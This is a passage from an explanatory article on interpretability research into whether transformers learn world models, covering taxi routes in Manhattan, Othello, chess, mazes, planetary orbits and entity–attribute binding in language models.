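The full test is very strict, so that 50% doesn't mean that the model confuses half of the city. Suppose each of the 30 continuations has 50 moves, so that each pair gets 1,500 checks. If the checks were independent, one disagreement in roughly 2,000 checks would be enough to fail half of the pairs.

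The score also depends on the 1% cut-off. In a smaller run, the random-walk model's compression precision was 46% at this cut-off but 79% at 0.01%, with distinction scores of at least 97%. At 0.0001%, compression precision rose to 99%, but distinction recall fell to 11% because the model also accepted many illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues say that their conclusions hold at every cut-off. None gives the random-walk model perfect scores, but the size of its apparent shortfall varies greatly with the cut-off.

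### Streets that do not exist

The researchers drew the map implied by a model's routes, using 6,400 routes it generated between random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and adds a real street whenever one fits the route. If the model makes an illegal move, the algorithm adds a false street of up to half a mile, choosing the one that allows the largest number of the following moves to be legal.

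The resulting map for the random-walk model contains streets that don't exist in Manhattan. Some leave an intersection in an impossible direction, such as a street labelled northwest that leads east, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below. For comparison, the researchers took correct routes and randomly changed moves at the model's error rate. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the model's mistakes.

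The errors could still be about the taxi's position rather than the streets. Suppose a model has a correct map but places the taxi three blocks from its true position. The model will make a move legal at the intersection where it places the taxi, then continue along real streets from there. The algorithm would draw a false street connecting the two places, and the reconstructed map would look incoherent even though the model had every street right.

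### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models could handle detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with either a random legal move or the legal move the model ranked lowest (an "adversarial" detour). The destination always remained reachable. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
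|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest paths | random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

Replacing one move in a hundred ruined about a third of the shortest-path model's routes. The random-walk model was robust to far more replaced moves, although it failed half of the compression tests.

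### The same tests on Othello

In Othello, a state is a board position, and different openings can lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues tested two models from Li and colleagues' study, one trained on random synthetic games and the other on championship games. Both had done well at predicting legal moves and on board probes.

The synthetic-game model scored 98% on compression, 99% on distinction precision and 100% on distinction recall. The championship model scored 0%, 65% and 27%. Without detours, both models produced legal games every time. The championship model completed 66% of its games legally when random legal moves replaced 1% of the moves, and 5% when they replaced 10%. The synthetic-game model stayed at 97% or higher even when half of the moves were random. Adversarial detours gave much the same results.

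We can't use the tests to determine whether a model uses heuristics. Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games passes them almost perfectly, yet researchers found the A4 rule and many other partial rules in a model of this kind, so a heuristic ensemble can evidently behave very coherently.

A model that fails the tests doesn't necessarily rely on heuristics. By Vafa and colleagues' definition, a model recovers an automaton only if it accepts exactly the valid continuations from every state, so failing shows that the model as a whole doesn't behave like the true map. It might fail because it combines rules such as "keep heading for the destination", because it has learned some streets wrongly, or because it has a good map but loses track of where the taxi is.

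Large language models showed similar inconsistency on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression precision was only 21%. It sometimes accepted a new clue after one set of statements and rejected it after another set that left the same seatings possible. These models could write out their reasoning, so the result is even weaker evidence about their internal computation.

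### What the training routes leave out

The difference in routes must explain why random walks worked better than noisy shortest paths. Both models have 1.5 billion weights, and the noisy-path model processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model.

A collection of sensible routes leaves out many legal moves. For example, a taxi on a shortest path never turns back. If a test history brings a taxi to an intersection from the direction of its destination, the right continuation is to turn round, but none of the shortest-path model's training routes do this. The same move would be ordinary after a different history that ends at the same intersection. This may be why the model's compression got worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

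Championship games have the same gap. They rarely contain illegal moves or legal blunders, so a model trained on them has no way to distinguish the two. Giving both a low probability predicts championship games well, but it counts as an error in a test of which moves are legal.

But random data isn't always better. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and tried to force each into an illegal move. Their strongest opponent looked one move ahead and chose the legal move that made an illegal reply from the model most likely. This method doesn't need the probability cut-off that they criticize in the earlier tests.

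All 24 models made illegal moves. The opponent succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction, but in only about 39% against one trained on 16 million human games. When each game began with 60 random moves instead of an opening from the training data, the success rate against the model trained on human games rose to 86%. That model had looked reliable partly because its games stayed close to positions in its training data.

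### Mazes with the map in the prompt

Looking inside a model can help show whether it lacks a map or has one and uses it badly. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) looked inside two six-layer transformers that solved 94% and 97% of their mazes. Each prompt lists the maze's connections, separated by semicolons, then gives a start and a target, and the model has to write the path between them.

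Attention heads in the first layer copy the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows it. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One model represented each connection with a single feature, while the other used a specific feature for each connection plus a general one for semicolons.

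Spies and colleagues tested whether the models used these features by switching on a feature for a connection that the maze didn't have. If the models relied on the features to represent the maze, their paths should then go through the wall. They often did, and adding connections worked better than removing them. This is good evidence that the representation of the maze helps determine the path, but it doesn't show how the model finds the path.

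One of the models couldn't solve mazes that listed more connections than any maze in its training data. But when the researchers added an extra connection internally, the model used that connection correctly in 35% of cases. So at least part of its failure on longer prompts came from reading the list rather than from using a bigger map.

These models are given an easier task than the taxi models, because each prompt contains the whole map. A taxi model has to infer the streets from millions of routes and store them in its weights.

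### Inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk taxi model and concluded that it does contain an accurate map of Manhattan. For each intersection, they averaged the model's internal vectors over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections. At layer 18 of 48, the resulting directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

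They tested whether the model uses this position by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but requiring a different move to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted the direction representing it from the model's vector and added the direction representing the other. If the model relies on the encoded position, it should choose the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used random intersections.

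The model also encodes which intersection each move leads to. When the researchers inserted the direction representing an intersection and followed it with a legal move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 77% of cases and was among the five that grew most in 93%. A separate set of probes identified the correct next intersection 89% of the time, even when the taxi was at an intersection left out of the probes' training.

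Another part of the vector works like a compass that points to the destination. After the researchers removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of taxis that reached a destination 18 or more moves away fell from 94% to 23%. The encoded intersection raises the scores of legal moves, and the compass raises the scores of moves towards the destination. The model therefore chooses a move partly by adding these two signals, much as subject and relation heads add up in factual recall. Using the compass alone would be a heuristic, since it would fail wherever no street leads towards the destination. The map is harder to describe as a collection of heuristics, because it stores particular streets and the model uses it in the same way across the city.

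### Why a model with a map still goes wrong

The directions for 4,516 intersections mostly share a space of 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for a different intersection can become stronger. This is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If both intersections allow only north and east, confusing them can't produce an illegal move.

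The signal gets much weaker when a taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary random walks meet both conditions, compared with 5.4% in routes like those Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map. These positions accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

The researchers could also produce such errors deliberately. They took 400 positions where the model was working normally and pushed its vector towards a wrong intersection. With the strongest push, 48% of its moves became illegal, and all of those were legal at the wrong intersection. This links the errors to the vector representing the wrong intersection.

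Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in compression failures. They examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the model had the taxi at the right intersection after both histories, and the errors came later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept 60 pairs of histories fixed and moved only the destination, from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, compression precision fell from 98% to 17%. The test therefore measures both whether the model recognizes that two histories lead to the same place and how well it keeps track of a taxi over a long drive.

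Weak position signals explain a good part of the model's failures, but many failures remained when the researchers strengthened those signals. They added the correct intersection's direction after every move, which raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. Compression precision rose only from 52% to 69%, and success under adversarial detours from 63% to 72%.

Longer training helps too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a narrower model on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. With 75% random detours, it produced valid routes 85% of the time, compared with 74% for Vafa and colleagues' model. Also training it to predict its own next internal vector raised this to 95% and increased compression precision from 65% to 71%. Using the original test code, Beckmann and colleagues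 measured compression precision of only 52% and 56% for the same two models. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several moves at once also improves compression, but Teoh and colleagues found no such gain.

In the models trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths, the averaged directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively, and probes rarely recovered where a street leads. Both models still had a working compass. They may therefore depend on something closer to heuristics, such as heading for the destination along familiar sequences of moves.

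But this is only a guess, because nobody has identified the rules that would produce their routes. The low figures also depend partly on the method. In a separate test of the shortest-path model, a trained probe found the taxi's position 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged directions. However, teleporting the taxi with the probe's directions succeeded in only 21% of cases, compared with 36% for the averaged ones. The model encodes much more about the taxi's position than can be read from the averaged directions, but neither method shows that it uses this information reliably.

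## A model trained on planetary orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predict where a planet will be, but they don't explain why orbits have this shape. Isaac Newton later explained it with a law of gravitation. The force between a planet and the sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's rules don't, such as the pull between two planets.

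A transformer that predicts orbits could have learned something like Kepler's rules, something like Newton's law, or a heuristic ensemble. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model and concluded that it had learned piecemeal heuristics. They based this on how the model adapted to new tasks, not on its internal vectors.

### Accurate orbits

The training data described 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Each sequence listed the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months, but not their masses. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token.

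The model has 109 million weights and predicts orbits in new solar systems very well (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Compared with guessing that the planet stays where it is, the model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

Many different functions fit the same few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. If a model has learned how a world works, it should favour functions that depend only on the state of that world. Vafa and colleagues test this in four steps:

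1. Choose the state that a correct world model would track.
2. Build many small datasets whose outputs depend only on that state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs.

When the output is 0 or 1, they use two measures:

R-IB = share of matching predictions for inputs in the same state
D-IB = 1 − share of matching predictions for inputs in different states

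Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both take it to position 2, while "right, right" takes it to position 3. Positions 2 and 3 can each have the output 0 or 1, which gives four possible datasets.

A model that tracks the position always makes the same prediction for the two histories that end at 2, so its R-IB is 1. It gives positions 2 and 3 different outputs in two of the four datasets, so its D-IB is 0.5. The researchers rescale both scores so that a perfect model gets 1. A model that looks only at the last move can't distinguish "right" from "right, right", so its D-IB for that pair is 0. It may also make different predictions for the two histories that end at 2, which would lower its R-IB.

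Orbits need a continuous version. For two inputs x and x′, the researchers calculate

I(x, x′) = −average of (prediction for x − prediction for x′)²

over all the fine-tuned copies. They compare the result with that of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. With 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the orbit model matched the oracle poorly. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

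### Five formulas for gravity

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict forces directly. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. They applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions, which they call galaxies.

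| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the equations resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance r. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample.

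The differences between the formulas are weak evidence for this. The same fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and the five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, so the formulas probably differ because the search found no stable fit. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, which was at most 0.001 in the simulations, the second formula is practically constant. The table shows that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't identify five rules inside the model.

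The task also requires information that the orbits barely contain. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so a model that sees only positions can't work out the full strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two true values for each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses. This time the search returned m₁/eʳ, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

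A smaller test shows why the result is hard to interpret. The researchers gave a planet's positions and 10 of its 450 force values to three commercial language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, without saying that the values were forces. Their predictions for the other 440 were mostly poor. These models can surely state Newton's law, so a model can fail this kind of test because it doesn't recognize that the law applies.

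### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello and to a line of up to five positions, like the one in the example. They compared transformers with several other designs, including the LSTM, an older network that updates a running memory at each step. After training, the transformer's top prediction was legal at least 99.9% of the time in both domains.

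| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer, before training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, after | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, before | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, after | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

In the line task, scores fell as the number of positions grew, and the transformer did worse than the other architectures. After learning to predict moves in Othello, the transformer had about the same R-IB as before and a lower D-IB.

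Yet the same training helped the transformer with new tasks that depend on the board. When the researchers fine-tuned it to say which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that had never learned to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues report that better probe scores went with better results on such tasks, but here the transformer with the lower score did better. A model with a low score can therefore still have useful information about the board.

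The researchers suspected that the models were grouping together states with the same legal next moves. On a line of five positions, for example, the counter can move both left and right from positions 2, 3 and 4. To test this, the researchers split D-IB into two parts. The transformer scored 0.63 for Othello boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. In both domains, all five designs scored higher for states with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to write out the board, the boards it got wrong often still had the right set of legal moves.

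This is good evidence that legal moves influence how the models extrapolate. It doesn't show that the models lose the finer details, because Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, which also had an accurate map.

### Three changes to the orbit model

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues asked why a transformer would fail to learn Newton's law and made three changes to the training.

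**Smoother coordinates.** With 7,000 separate tokens per coordinate, nothing tells an untrained model that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Experiments on simple waves suggested that, for V bins and D training tokens,

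1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins helps, and using continuous coordinates removes the problem.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because the model needs distances to calculate forces. But they tested only the token vectors, and later layers could build a better map. A model that predicts orbits this accurately must somehow distinguish nearby positions.

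**Noisy histories.** Continuous coordinates also let small errors build up when the model predicts many steps in a row, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates predicted better than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

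**A shorter memory.** Even with both changes, a transformer that could see 100 past positions didn't represent forces precisely. Newton's law needs much less history. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous − Δt² × GM × current / r³

where the star is at the origin and has mass M. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. Liu and colleagues therefore limited the model to the two latest positions.

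They used linear probes to distinguish a model that fits ellipses from one that represents forces. They trained one set to predict the strength and components of the force, and the other to predict the lengths of the ellipse's axes and a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is. The table shows the approximate R² at the best layer.

| Positions visible to the model | Force | Ellipse |
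|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, more history gradually made the ellipse easier to read and the force harder to read. Models with more history also predicted orbits better, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

The contrast is clear, but an R² of 0.9 means each model still contains a lot of information about the other description. Liu and colleagues also didn't change the encoded force or ellipse to check whether the predicted path would change to match.

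Their results may explain the earlier finding, but they don't refute it. The model given a long history, which is closest to the original, also used something other than Newton's law. Nothing in its training rewards calculating forces if fitting a curve predicts better. But Liu and colleagues didn't run the inductive bias probe on their own models, so it's unknown whether the one given a short history would pass.

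They also used simpler data, in which every star had the same mass. In the original data the mass varied, so a model would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a star pulls. The researchers chose the limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, so the experiment is weak evidence that a transformer would discover an unknown law by itself.

### Whether fine-tuning erases the physics

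In a second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that probing a model by fine-tuning it damages the knowledge the probe is supposed to reveal. They replicated the 109-million-weight orbit model and compared ways of predicting forces in systems outside the range of its training data. Predictions from a linear probe on the unchanged model had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.65 after fine-tuning only the last layer and 0.05 after fine-tuning the whole model. A probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the model had made the force easier to extract than it was from the coordinates alone.

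Fine-tuning also made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read, but not the star's mass. Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. Their criticism fits the experiment on our solar system, but it may not apply to the larger dataset behind the five formulas, where Vafa and colleagues say they varied the star's mass.

The linear probe's success doesn't show that the model had learned Newton's law either. Symbolic regression on its predictions found a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. Force is strongest near the star, so even a rough measure of closeness would correlate with it. The two probes' results are compatible, since the linear probe shows that the model contains approximate information about force, and the inductive bias probe shows that the model doesn't readily use that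 information when fine-tuned.

### A short rule other than Newton's

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites the orbit experiment as evidence that models often fail to internalise real mechanisms despite predicting well.

 That reading of *From Observation to Insight* is compatible with a heuristic ensemble, but also with a model that fits ellipses.

A model that fits an ellipse would estimate the orbit's size, shape and orientation, and the planet's position and speed, then move the planet forward along the curve. The same few steps work for every planet. They would also be exact for the original training data, because Vafa and colleagues left out the gravitational pull between planets and generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time.

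Kepler's rules fail on identifiable inputs, such as two heavy planets that pass close to each other. By that standard they are a heuristic, but a single one that applies the same way everywhere, and an ensemble needs many. Failing to find Newton's law in a model is therefore not by itself evidence of a heuristic ensemble.

Nobody has shown which description fits the original model. Vafa and colleagues didn't identify any heuristics inside it, and Liu and colleagues looked for ellipses only in their own models. Researchers could change the vector that seems to encode an orbit's shape and check whether the predicted path follows the new ellipse. They could also give the model the early positions of two heavy planets that are about to pass each other. A model that fits ellipses should wrongly predict that each planet will stay on its old ellipse, and we wouldn't expect a collection of unrelated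 heuristics to make that mistake every time.

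## How models record which attribute belongs to which entity

Binding means representing which attribute in a text belongs to which entity. It is the strongest candidate in language models for a general procedure, one that applies the same few steps to every case.

In the prompt "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Bob lives in the city of", the right next word is "Rome". Facts from training don't help, because Bob could be anyone. Swapping Paris and Rome changes the answer to "Paris" but keeps the same words in the prompt. A model that only added up how strongly each word is associated with each city would therefore score the cities the same way in both prompts and get one prompt wrong.

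The right answer depends on the order of the cities together with the person in the question. A preference for the first or last city therefore wouldn't be enough, and no sum of separate preferences can handle all four combinations, as with Anna and Ben. The model has to connect Rome with Bob while it reads, a task known as the binding problem.

### A tag for each pair

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models use binding IDs to record which attribute belongs to which entity. A binding ID is an internal tag that marks an entity and its attribute as a pair but contains no information about either. In the paper's main example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. Most of the tests used the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's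 LLaMA.

In their account, the model adds each tag to the vectors that represent the words:

vector at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b₁
vector at "France" = g(France) + c₁
vector at "Bob" = f(Bob) + b₂
vector at "Thailand" = g(Thailand) + c₂

Here f and g give the part of the vector that represents the word itself, and b₁ and c₁ are the two halves of the first tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's and then names its capital. The same procedure would work for any names and countries.

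### Moving vectors between prompts

If the account is right, the vector at "France" contains the country and a tag but nothing about Alice. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. To test it, they ran the model on a second prompt with different people and countries, and copied single vectors from it into the first prompt. They kept the vectors at all the other words fixed, so the change couldn't spread to them.

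Suppose the second prompt begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy". The vector at "Italy" also carries the first tag, so if it replaces the one at "France", the model should answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. The model did so. If the vector at "Italy" had recorded that Italy belonged to Carol, moving it alone would have left Alice without a city. When the researchers also moved the name's vector, the model gave the new city for the new name and spread its probability about evenly when asked about the old name.

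But the model could also have matched Alice with the imported country because both were in the first sentence. To rule this out, Feng and Steinhardt changed the vectors' apparent positions without changing the vectors themselves. This is possible because LLaMA uses rotary position embeddings, which supply each token's position separately at every layer. They moved the two names past each other until they had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. The model kept nearly all its original pairings, a property they call position independence.

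Moving the countries slightly raised the score of whichever one seemed to come later, regardless of who the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it by subtracting the median score for each place in the list. Their accuracies therefore measure whether the model distinguishes the pairs, not how often its uncorrected answer would be right.

### Exchanging the tags

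The most direct test changes only the tags. The researchers averaged the vectors at the first name and at the second name over 500 prompts, then subtracted the first average from the second. The names cancel out, which leaves an estimate of b₂ − b₁. Adding this difference to "Alice" and subtracting it from "Bob" should swap their tags, and so swap the cities the model assigns to them. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the original text supports.

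| Change to the vectors | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size, countries or names | 98% | 100% |

The scoring compares only the two places named in the text, so an accuracy near zero means the model almost always chose the other person's place. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, which would be hard to explain if the edits had merely damaged the vectors.

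In a 13-billion-weight LLaMA, mixtures of several tags usually worked as new tags if the two pairs' tags were far enough apart. When the tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, as if the model could no longer distinguish the pairs.

### Other tasks and larger models

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether different tasks share the same tags. In prompts with three people and three countries, they removed the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). They then added tags estimated from another task.

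| Source of the tags | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---:|
| Capitals | 88% |
| All the names first, then all the countries | 87% |
| People and the foods they like | 80% |
| Shapes and their colours | 71% |
| People and short biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

In the second row's prompts, each name is far from its country, so the tag can't just mark neighbouring words. The biographies are a poor test of the attribute half of the tag, because each is about a sentence long and the method changes only one place in it.

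The tags also affected later reasoning. In a harder task, the question stated which colour each city's resident liked, then asked which colour Elizabeth liked. The largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, was right 73% to 79% of the time. Swapping either set of tags reduced this to between 24% and 28%. A complete reversal of the model's answers would produce roughly the same result, because it already got about a quarter of these questions wrong. The mechanism also worked for statements with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", although each test kept one part constant.

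Swapping tags worked better in larger models, in both the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the smaller models didn't clearly show the mechanism. This part of the models' behaviour was therefore easier to describe at larger scales, at least on short, regular prompts.

### Multiple choice

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. They gave Tülu-13B, a version of LLaMA further trained to follow instructions, two labelled options followed by a film review to classify. The options were "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" in one prompt, and the labels were swapped in another.

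Copying the vectors at the end of the option text and the following space from one prompt to the other made the model use the other labels almost every time, so those vectors must have contained the label as well as the option. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, because the model attaches the label to the option without a tag in between. With binding IDs, by contrast, the vector at the end of "Negative" should be the same in both prompts, because the word and its place in the list haven't changed.

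Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a different sequence in two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, linear probes could identify the list position of the option the model would choose. Probes could identify its letter only near the point where the model had to write it. When the researchers shuffled the letters without retraining the probes, the probes after the last option still identified the correct position but not the new letter. The researchers conclude that the models first choose an option and then look up its letter, and report that patching experiments support this.

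The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Wong and colleagues put the question before the options, so a model could choose while reading the list. Feng and Steinhardt put the review last, so the model had to store each label with its option before the review showed which label was needed.

### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that models use the order in which a text mentions its entities as the tag, rather than an arbitrary code. They call this information the ordering ID.

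Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in the final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes lay along one direction in the order they were mentioned.

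The researchers then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The items after the coffee and the stone in the list were a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for Box Z | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The model went through the list almost in order, repeating the map and skipping the coat. According to Dai and colleagues, such slips happen because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, and one step may be too short to reach the next range or long enough to skip it.

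To test whether the direction encoded the number of boxes or the number of tokens that came before a box, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths at the start of the text. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the order of the boxes but barely with the number of filler tokens. This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that apparent token position hardly matters.

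Order of mention is distinct from binding, however. Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "The coffee and Box Z are scattered around", and the models still encoded the order almost as clearly. Models therefore seem to keep an index of order whether or not anything needs binding, and to use it to look up an attribute when a question calls for it. The edits changed the index in the question, for example from first to second, so they don't show how the model recorded the pairs while reading the list, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

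### Three ways to find the answer

A model that depends on order has to distinguish the tenth pair in a list from the eleventh. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested much longer lists than Feng and Steinhardt had, with up to 20 groups of entities. They studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. They tested all nine models on two of their ten tasks, and two of the models on all ten.

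They found that the models combine three mechanisms, and they designed pairs of prompts in which each mechanism would give a different answer. For example:

- **Original prompt:** "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- **Second prompt:** "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The researchers take the vector at the last position of the second prompt, from a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and insert it into the model's run on the original prompt. The new answer depends on what the vector contains.

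| Mechanism | Information in the inserted vector | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
| No effect | | tea |

The positional mechanism uses the order of the pairs, like Dai and colleagues' ordering ID. The lexical mechanism, the most intuitive one, looks up the name from the question and retrieves the food paired with it.

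The reflexive mechanism exists because a transformer can't use information from later words. Suppose a text says "Tim loves tea" and then asks "Who loves tea?" The vector at "Tim" can't record that Tim goes with tea, because "tea" comes later. Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it to "Tim".

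In the example, a reflexive pointer to "pie" would produce the same result as a copy of the answer "pie". To distinguish the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which wasn't in the original prompt. When they patched the same layer as before, the model didn't answer "cod", which suggests that the inserted vector contained a pointer to a word missing from the original prompt. The model did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later, because by then it had retrieved the word itself.

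They also blocked attention between words in Gemma 2 2B. When the answer came before the question's word in the list, blocking attention from that word in the question to its earlier occurrence reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after it, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the word in the question couldn't attend to any of the entities in the list. This is good evidence that reflexive retrieval needs an extra step that lexical retrieval doesn't.

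### Blurred in the middle

The positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end of a 20-item list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other middle answers matched none of the three mechanisms but came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated. For example, a signal for the tenth group might produce an answer from the ninth or twelfth.

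The blurring increased with the number of groups. To check that longer text wasn't the cause, the researchers padded shorter lists with neutral sentences until they were as long as the list of 20. The results changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words. Probes also had more trouble identifying the middle places than the first and last ones. Feng and Steinhardt had found that models confuse pairs whose tags are too close together, which would also explain the blurring, although the two studies used different models.

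The lexical and reflexive signals are sharper, each favouring one group. The reflexive signal matters more when the answer comes first in its clause, the lexical signal matters more when it comes last, and both contribute when it is in the middle.

To test whether this account was complete, Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned it into a formula for the score of the answer from group i:

score(i) = w × N(i) + l (if i is the lexical group) + r (if i is the reflexive group)

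N is a bell curve centred on the positional group, and its width depends on that group's place in the list. The weights l and r also depend on the place of the group each one boosts. With 20 groups, this makes 44 adjustable numbers. The researchers fitted these numbers to Gemma 2 2B's behaviour after patching, then compared the formula's probabilities with the model's on combinations of the three signals that were left out of the fitting. In the table, a score of 1 would mean identical probabilities.

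| Signals in the formula | Answer first in clause | Middle | Last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
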